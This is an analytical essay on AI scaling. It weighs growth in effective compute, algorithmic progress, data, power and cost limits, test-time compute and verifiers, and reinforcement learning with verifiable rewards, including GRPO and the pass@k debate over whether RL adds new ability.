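Genewein and colleagues base the case for scaling on three growth rates. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation. Investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold. Better algorithms mean that a given result needs only a third of the computation it needed a year earlier, which has the same effect as owning three times the hardware. Multiplying these gives growth in "effective compute":

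$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold a year. If that rate continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion, and for every copy of an AI system running today, developers could run more copies than there are people.

If performance keeps following power laws, individual systems will keep improving, and nothing in those laws implies that they will stop at human level. If they do stall near that level, growth in computing power would still make it possible to run millions of fast copies. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, so they see the central question as whether the growth can last long enough.

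How much ability additional computation produces seems to me at least as uncertain. In the models that Ho and colleagues studied, ten times the training computation added about 0.39 units of capability, or nine points on the public index, regardless of the starting point. Exponential growth in computation therefore produced linear growth in the score. But Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time people take to do it. Nine points therefore correspond to tasks about four times as long. The same progress looks steady when measured by the score and explosive when measured by task length, and neither scale defines a level that would count as superintelligence.

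The algorithmic factor is also the hardest to measure. Ho and colleagues modelled capability as

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is the number of training operations, $k$ is the benefit of more computation, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. Within a family of models built to one recipe, $b$ stays the same, so the differences between its members reveal $k$. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, every year.

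That is twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, but the range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because $k$ differs across the three families. Compounding widens this range. With hardware and investment as above, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 700 in five years if algorithms did not improve, 180,000 with threefold annual improvement, 5.8 million with sixfold, and 230 billion with fiftyfold.

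The distinction between more computation and better algorithms is itself unclear. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep ever larger clusters of chips busy. If they succeed, an outsider sees more computation but no better algorithms, even though the growth depended on the engineers' inventions.

Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues caution that such prices also reflect competition and more efficient serving. Falling prices are good evidence for the part of the argument that relies on running many copies, because they measure how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper. They are weaker evidence that the best model will keep improving.

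### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. The count covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

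Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic's Mythos model took around $10^{27}$ floating-point operations to train, and adds that the long-run trend in training computation pointed to roughly the same figure. In a March 2025 statement posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be "much bigger".

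Greenblatt's guess may still be right. Vladimir Nesov notes in the LessWrong discussion that "most" allows the largest models to be exceptions, and he guesses that Fable 5 took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The long-run trend describes the largest training runs in the industry, so a few very large ones would be enough to continue it.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to algorithmic progress, which he suggests might let a developer stay at the frontier without ever using more than $10^{26}$ operations in one run. The rates above make this plausible. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they give the same gain as a tenfold increase in computation after about 15 months, and at threefold a year, after about 25 months. Anthropic published no rate of its own, so we can't tell from its disclosure which rate is closer, but the disclosure is hard to reconcile with the bottom of Ho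 and colleagues' range, where algorithms hardly improve.

Better algorithms make the size of a training run a less reliable guide to a model's ability. An ability that forecasters expected from the first run of $10^{27}$ operations may appear earlier, in a run a tenth of that size. Forecasts also become less certain, because outsiders can count chips and power stations in advance but usually learn of a better algorithm only after it has worked. The same problem affects laws such as California's SB 53, which uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$.

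Kaplan still considers raw computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. More experiments should lead to more algorithmic discoveries, so a developer's total computation over a year is probably a better guide to its progress than its largest training run. The three growth rates are therefore not independent, and a slowdown in hardware could also slow algorithmic progress.

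Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, a co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, although Anthropic cannot see their figures.

### Running out of text

Training a large model by the Chinchilla rule requires a lot of text. With 20 tokens per parameter, $6ND$ equals $0.3D^2$, so a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues, in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

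By the same rule, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ operations, 270 times the level that most 2026 Claude models stayed under. Developers often use more text per parameter than the rule recommends. At 60 tokens per parameter, Nesov's guess for one recent Claude model, the largest possible run drops to $9 \times 10^{27}$ operations. However, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training on new text. The supply of text is therefore limited but does not yet constrain runs of the size that Anthropic describes, and better algorithms postpone the shortage by making each run smaller.

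Developers can also train on text that models write, but doing this naively damages the next model. Suppose one sentence in a thousand concerns some rare subject, and a model generates a thousand sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the subject. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences won't learn that the subject exists. Over several generations, more and more of the rare material disappears. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this "model collapse", but its procedure replaced most or all of the human text at each step. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) instead added the synthetic text to the original data, and the collapse did not occur.

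Keeping model-generated data from degrading a model is easier than generating data better than the human originals. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won. For text, Genewein and colleagues suggest simulations, interactive environments, and searches whose best results become training data. They leave open whether degeneration will remain a problem for AGI-level models.

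The loss curves show no sign of a data wall so far. thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, which fits the common belief that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. The loss then fell sharply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

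Part of this could be an artefact. The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve. Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart does not show how much computation each model used, so readers cannot tell whether the gains came from larger runs, better algorithms or a better mix of training text. Anthropic's curve provides some independent support. Its loss, on a different scale, fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, roughly twice the average pace of the previous three years. Some acceleration looks real, but the factor of seven may be specific to OpenAI's test.

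### Power, chips and money

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. Electricity would limit it to about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations and chip production to about $9 \times 10^{29}$. Training runs that grow fourfold a year would take five and a half years to go from $10^{26}$ operations to the lower limit, a 2,000-fold increase. Other uses of the same chips and power, including experiments and serving hundreds of millions of users, put more immediate pressure on training runs.

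Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that chip fabrication, the expansion of electricity grids and the bandwidth between chips could slow progress. It considers a stall unlikely because every ability the company can measure has kept improving on trend. This is a reasonable response to concerns about diminishing returns but a poor one to concerns about supply, because those trends come from a period when the supply of chips and power was growing quickly.

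Money is the firmest limit on scaling. Investment that grows 2.5-fold a year from a base of $100 billion would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in seven and a half years. That growth rate therefore has to fall within a decade, whatever happens to the technology. Developers may also choose to slow down. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

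If investment stayed flat, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute about 4.5-fold a year, provided that algorithmic progress did not slow as well. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

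## Spending more computation on each answer

Developers can use cheaper computation to train larger models or to let an existing model do more work on each question. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while it answers. AlphaGo Zero's search during play was an early example.

Language models at first wrote one answer from beginning to end. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers began to draw many answers from the same model and keep one, chosen by majority vote or with the help of a verifier. According to figures quoted by the evaluation group METR (2026), AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, solved almost no problems with one attempt at each, over 15 percent with a thousand attempts and over 30 percent with a million.

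There are now four common ways to spend test-time compute:

- The model writes a longer chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer, so that later steps can build on earlier ones.
- It answers the question many times from scratch, and a vote or a verifier picks one answer.
- It proposes several versions of the next step, a verifier scores them, and the search continues from the best.
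- It reads its own earlier attempt and writes a revised one.

### What repeated attempts can reach

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ = 1 percent of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent with 100 attempts and about 99 percent with 500. If $p$ is zero, making more attempts doesn't help.

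On a real benchmark, $p$ varies from problem to problem. If a benchmark had four equal groups of problems that a model solved 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent of the time, ten attempts at each problem would solve 19 percent of the benchmark, 100 would solve 43 percent, 1,000 would solve 68 percent, and 10,000 would solve 91 percent. Each tenfold increase adds roughly 25 points without any improvement in the model, because the extra attempts solve most of the next group.

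*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports curves of this kind for mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 answers per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs and feature requests, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt.

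If the model had had the same 15.9 percent chance on every issue, 20 attempts would have solved 97 percent of them. But 44 percent remained unsolved after 250 attempts, so its chance on many issues was far below 1 percent. A model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write any solution, but eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

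### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but a user still has to find the correct one. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, on average, the verifier accepts all 100 correct answers and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are wrong, and more attempts would not change that share.

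If the verifier accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

For a problem that the model solves only 0.1 percent of the time, the share of the same verifier's accepted answers that are correct drops to 9 percent. A verifier that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones, which are the ones that need many attempts. To pick out a solution that turns up once in a million attempts, a verifier must wrongly accept far fewer than one answer in a million. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to that standard, but few other verifiers do.

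Brown and colleagues measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. When a small Llama model generated 100 answers per problem, at least one was correct for 82.9 percent of the problems. With 10,000 answers, this rose to 98.4 percent. They then tried selecting an answer by majority voting and with a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it fails when the correct one is rare.

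Even software tests are imperfect. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. Of the 122 contest problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

The benefit of generating several answers depends heavily on the verifier that chooses among them. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 contest problems. In 457 of the 500 cases, at least one program was correct. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests from the problem statement gave 453 correct submissions. Asking the same model to judge its own three programs gave only 376, fewer than the 419 that the models got right with a single attempt. Much of this loss occurred because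 the judge failed to name a program, and keeping the first program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

### Searching over steps and revising

Repeating independent attempts until one succeeds takes much more computation when solutions are long. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes a 100-step solution without error in 0.6 percent of attempts, so it needs about 170 attempts on average to produce one correct solution. With a reliable check after each step, it could redo only the steps that failed and would need about 105 steps in total.

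In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a verifier to score partial solutions. To get its training data, they had the model continue many times from a given step and recorded the fraction of attempts that reached the right answer. The verifier learned to predict that fraction, much as AlphaZero's network learned to predict the winner from a position.

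In one search method, called beam search, the model might write 16 versions of the first step. The verifier keeps the best four, the model writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until there are 16 complete solutions to choose from. Beam search beat choosing among independent attempts when the computing budget was small, but often did worse when it was larger. On easy questions, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, because the search turned up solutions that the verifier overrated, some padded with repetitive steps and others only one or two steps long. Beam search helped consistently on harder questions, except for the hardest fifth, where no method made much progress.

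Revision had a similar weakness. Asking a model to correct itself rarely helped, so Snell and colleagues trained one on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy rose with each revision, but it also turned about 38 percent of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so they had to use a vote or a verifier to choose an answer from the whole sequence.

Snell and colleagues found that easy questions benefited most from revision and harder ones from a mixture of revision and fresh attempts, so they chose the method by difficulty. This sometimes matched the usual approach with a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256. However, they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 answers and did not count that computation. Achieving the fourfold saving therefore requires a way to recognise hard questions using much less computation.

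### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, did much of this within one long answer. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to notice mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first one failed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent with one answer each. Repeated attempts can add to the gains from longer reasoning. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent.

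OpenAI's chart plots o1's accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale, so the steady rise it shows means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation again. Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of longer answers from that of better training in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model that he assumes it was built on. On the hardest MATH problems, the newer model scored 34 points higher, but only six points higher when both models wrote answers of the same length. The other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Across three benchmarks, longer answers accounted for 63 to 92 percent of the gain.

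These figures describe one model from early 2025. Spending per answer can also rise without any loss of efficiency. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Progress is running into a cost limit only if the cost of computation is rising relative to what a person would charge for the same work.

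Users can now often choose how much a model reasons. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes five or six effort settings for each of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026. A benchmark score therefore means little unless the computation budget is known. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different budgets, and that success rates rose by up to 25 percent with more computation. In cybersecurity, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allow, and solved some tasks for the first time as a result.

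*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some newer models keep improving when given far more computation per task than they used in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably gained nothing from a million tokens if their training included chains of thought of only up to 100,000. Where compute extrapolation works, a developer with enough money can see abilities that ordinary tests of the same model would miss, and safety evaluators will find it harder to establish what a model cannot do.

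### A longer search or a larger model

If search can replace training, a small model with a large search budget should match a bigger one. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters, using a well-chosen search method and a step verifier, outperformed one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. The best method depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

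Snell and colleagues compared their searches with a model about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation for training and use. Let $R$ be the number of tokens a model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. Since training takes about $6N$ operations per token and answering about $2N$, the smaller model can spend

$$14 + \frac{3 \times 13}{R}$$

times as much computation per answer as it would without search. At $R = 0.16$ that is about 258 times, but at $R = 22$ it is only 16 times. Search came out ahead on easy and intermediate questions and when use was light. The larger model was usually better on hard questions or under heavy use.

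In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that a tenfold cut in training computation generally requires about $10^{1.4}$, or 25, times as much computation per answer to compensate. This is worse than the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex. In every period that MIRI examined, performance also levelled off beyond some number of tokens, though at a higher level for models with more training.

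Search with a cheap model can cost more and solve fewer problems than a single attempt by a better model. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three attempts and a judging step on 60 mathematics problems. It solved 52, at 17.6 cents each at peak prices, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt at 10.3 cents. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, Flash was cheaper but still less accurate. On tasks that required operating apps or a computer terminal, no form of extra computation improved the average result, often because the models failed to produce a usable plan. These tests used at most four times the budget of a single attempt, so they provide little evidence about very large searches.

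List prices are a poor guide to which model will cost less to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) found that in 32 percent of the pairs tested, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, mainly because models differ in how many tokens and steps they use. Even the same model could use almost ten times as many reasoning tokens in one run as in another on the same question.

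Costs matter less when a single answer is very valuable. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI also reported how the probability of solving it changed with test-time compute. A model can therefore have a useful chance of solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and extra computation can raise that chance. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, a result that takes $1,000 of computation today will cost about $6 in two years.

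For superintelligence, it matters whether the returns from more computation last over long projects. According to METR's note, AI agents do better than people on small budgets for most tasks today, but people do better on large ones because the agents' scores level off sooner. The note allows that this may be temporary. As long as it holds, giving a model more time will not make it equal to thousands of experts working for ten years.

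### Training on what the search finds

A language model can learn from the results of its own search, as AlphaZero did. If it solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 500 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one correct solution. Training on that solution may raise its chance of solving similar problems, including some it previously could not solve.

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The system selects problems that the model usually fails and builds a tree of possible solution steps for each. A checker compares the final answers with the known ones, and the system passes the result back along the path, giving more credit or blame to steps near the end. If no path reaches the right answer, the system picks the wrong path on which the model was most confident, so that training can make that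 mistake less likely. It stores correct solutions to avoid searching for them again.

The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.70 to 62.95 percent after 50 training steps, which took 330 GPU hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached only 62.02 percent after 1,883 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues present this as a 5.7-fold saving, counting only the additional training. Including the 24,000 GPU hours already used to train the starting model reduces the saving to about 6 percent.

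The first version of DeepSearch's tree search lowered the average to 60.27 percent, and the gain appeared only after changes to how the system assigned credit and chose which steps to explore. DeepSearch is evidence that a language model can learn from its own search, but so far the gain is tiny compared with AlphaZero's.

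## Training on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is simpler than DeepSearch's tree search and has had a much larger effect. A model writes several complete answers to a problem, a program checks which are right, and training makes the right ones more likely. RLVR is the main method behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

### The limits of imitation and human ratings

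Before RLVR, developers mostly taught models to reason by training them on worked solutions, many written by people. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argue that this caps a model's performance at the level of its examples. Written solutions also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn those steps.

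Training on human examples doesn't strictly cap a model at human ability, since a model that has read millions of people's work can combine knowledge that no single person has. But, like AlphaGo's imitation of expert moves, this training doesn't reward a solution for being better than the example.

Human ratings relax the limit somewhat. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so this can push a model past its examples, but only as far as raters can tell which answer is better. A rater who can't follow a proof may prefer it just because it looks convincing. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rating gets more expensive as solutions get longer, and that raters may themselves need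 a model's help when problems are near or above expert difficulty.

A program that compares a final answer with the known one has neither problem. It rewards a correct answer equally whether the method is standard or one that no person would have thought of, much as AlphaGo Zero could earn rewards under the rules of Go by playing unfamiliar corner sequences. Guo and colleagues therefore expect machines to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively.

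But if the check needs an answer key, somebody has already solved the problem. Training on checkable answers leads beyond human ability only if the skill carries over to unsolved problems, or if the check works without a key, as software tests and proof checkers do.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned this idea into a forecast. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Five conditions make a task suitable:

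- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions, so that a better attempt earns more than a worse one.

Tasks differ in how long an answer takes to check compared with how long it takes to produce. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet takes a minute to propose but years to test. Developers can sometimes make checking faster by preparing in advance. Reading a stranger's program for mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can use them to check any number of programs.

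The programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), gives a similar list and adds that the environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt. An algebra problem meets this condition, unlike a product launch, which a company can't go back and redo.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. However, he notes that a benchmark that didn't meet them would have trouble becoming popular. The benchmarks therefore show that AI does well on checkable tasks, but they include too few uncheckable ones for a fair comparison.

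The fifth condition also matters more than it looks. A computer can instantly check two proposed prime factors of a 600-digit number. But a wrong guess gets no reward and gives no hint about what to try next, so a system that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a smoother score, but this helps only if the system sometimes passes.

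### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without any worked solutions. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek also set a few formatting rules but did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

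The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works on one question at a time:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

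4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive "advantage" $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose that two answers out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Other groups of eight give:

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
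|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare right answer to a question has a large effect on training, as does a rare wrong one. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

If a model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers includes both right and wrong ones is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With DeepSeek's group size of 16, that chance is nearly 100 percent at $p$ = 50 percent, 15 percent at 1 percent, and 1.6 percent at 0.1 percent. Training questions should therefore be neither too easy nor too hard, and the suitable range shifts as the model improves.

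The last step needs some restraint, because a group of 16 is a small sample. Let $\rho_i$ be the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

For a correct answer, the first term grows as the answer becomes more likely, but within a single update it stops growing once $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. The second term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

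An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its task is hard because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean reward for the same purpose, which takes no extra memory. But it gives every token in an answer the same credit, so if the final answer is right, training reinforces any mistakes along the way as well as their corrections.

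### R1-Zero's results

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy with one answer per question rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7 percent, far above the average for human competitors.

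The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model began to check its work and to try other approaches when one failed, so part of the improvement came from learning to use more test-time compute. Accuracy jumped again late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens.

R1-Zero started with more knowledge than AlphaZero, which began with random moves. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including reasoning written out step by step. Some web pages in its training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add these answers deliberately, but the model may have learned from them some of the reasoning that reinforcement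 learning later brought out.

Software engineering improved much less, because running the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it. The tasks could be checked, but only slowly, which supports Wei's second condition. Slow testing looks more like an engineering problem than a permanent limit.

### New ability or better reliability

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model never could, become more consistent on problems that the base model already solved occasionally, or both. If RLVR only improves consistency, it can't take a model far beyond what its pretrained base model could already solve by luck.

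Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For example, a base model might have a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on any one attempt. After training, it might solve 80 percent of the problems nine times out of ten but no longer be able to solve the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would score 72 percent and the base model 5 percent. With 32 attempts, the base model would score 81 percent, while the trained model could not score above 80.

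Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found that the base models had usually produced at least one valid solution.

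Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the curve at every number of attempts. But it requires a stronger model, so it can't be the source of the strongest model's abilities.

In reply, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that the earlier training runs were too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a more varied set of reasoning tasks, and they report that it found strategies its base model did not find even with extensive sampling. However, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes fell, and proposes sampling more answers per question instead.

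#### What the 2026 studies found

The evidence for crossing curves is weaker than either side had assumed. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one narrowly passed a statistical test for a crossover, and none passed after a correction for testing multiple models. The limit on answer length also distorts the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31 percent of its answers, compared with 12 percent for its trained version.

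Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the two with 7 billion did not.

The real crossovers occurred because the trained model got stuck on a single wrong answer to each of some problems, between 2 and 3 percent of those the base model could solve. On average, training made hard problems easier. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

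The stuck problems matter only when $k$ is large. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.01 percent, the chance within 256 attempts drops to 2.5 percent. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theorem along these lines, in which a crossover happens if and only if the losses from training reach far enough into the hardest problems. Yue's result and the ProRL result could then both be right about different training runs.

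*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training causes such losses. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's attempts on a few approaches. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the average score of the paper's model on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent with 256.

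They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model on difficult benchmarks. Such problems can still train the model if wrong answers get a reward of −1, whereas under GRPO a group with no successes would have no effect. Even in ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. That is suggestive, but 256 failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach, since a model with a 0.2 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 60 percent of the time.

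These experiments used fairly small models, mostly on competition mathematics. They don't settle what happens in the much longer training runs of frontier developers.

#### Why reliability may be enough

On long problems, reliability is hard to distinguish from ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model's chance of completing a solution is the product of its chances of getting each step right. Raising its success rate per step from 95 to 99.9 percent therefore raises its chance of completing a 100-step solution from 0.6 to 90 percent. With 1,000 steps, a model at 99.9 percent would still succeed 37 percent of the time, while a model at 95 percent would need more attempts than anyone could run.

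So even if training only makes existing skills more reliable, it can make an otherwise impossible project feasible. It doesn't matter that a base model could in theory produce the solution by luck if that would take longer than the age of the universe. Pass@k on short competition problems would show little of this effect.

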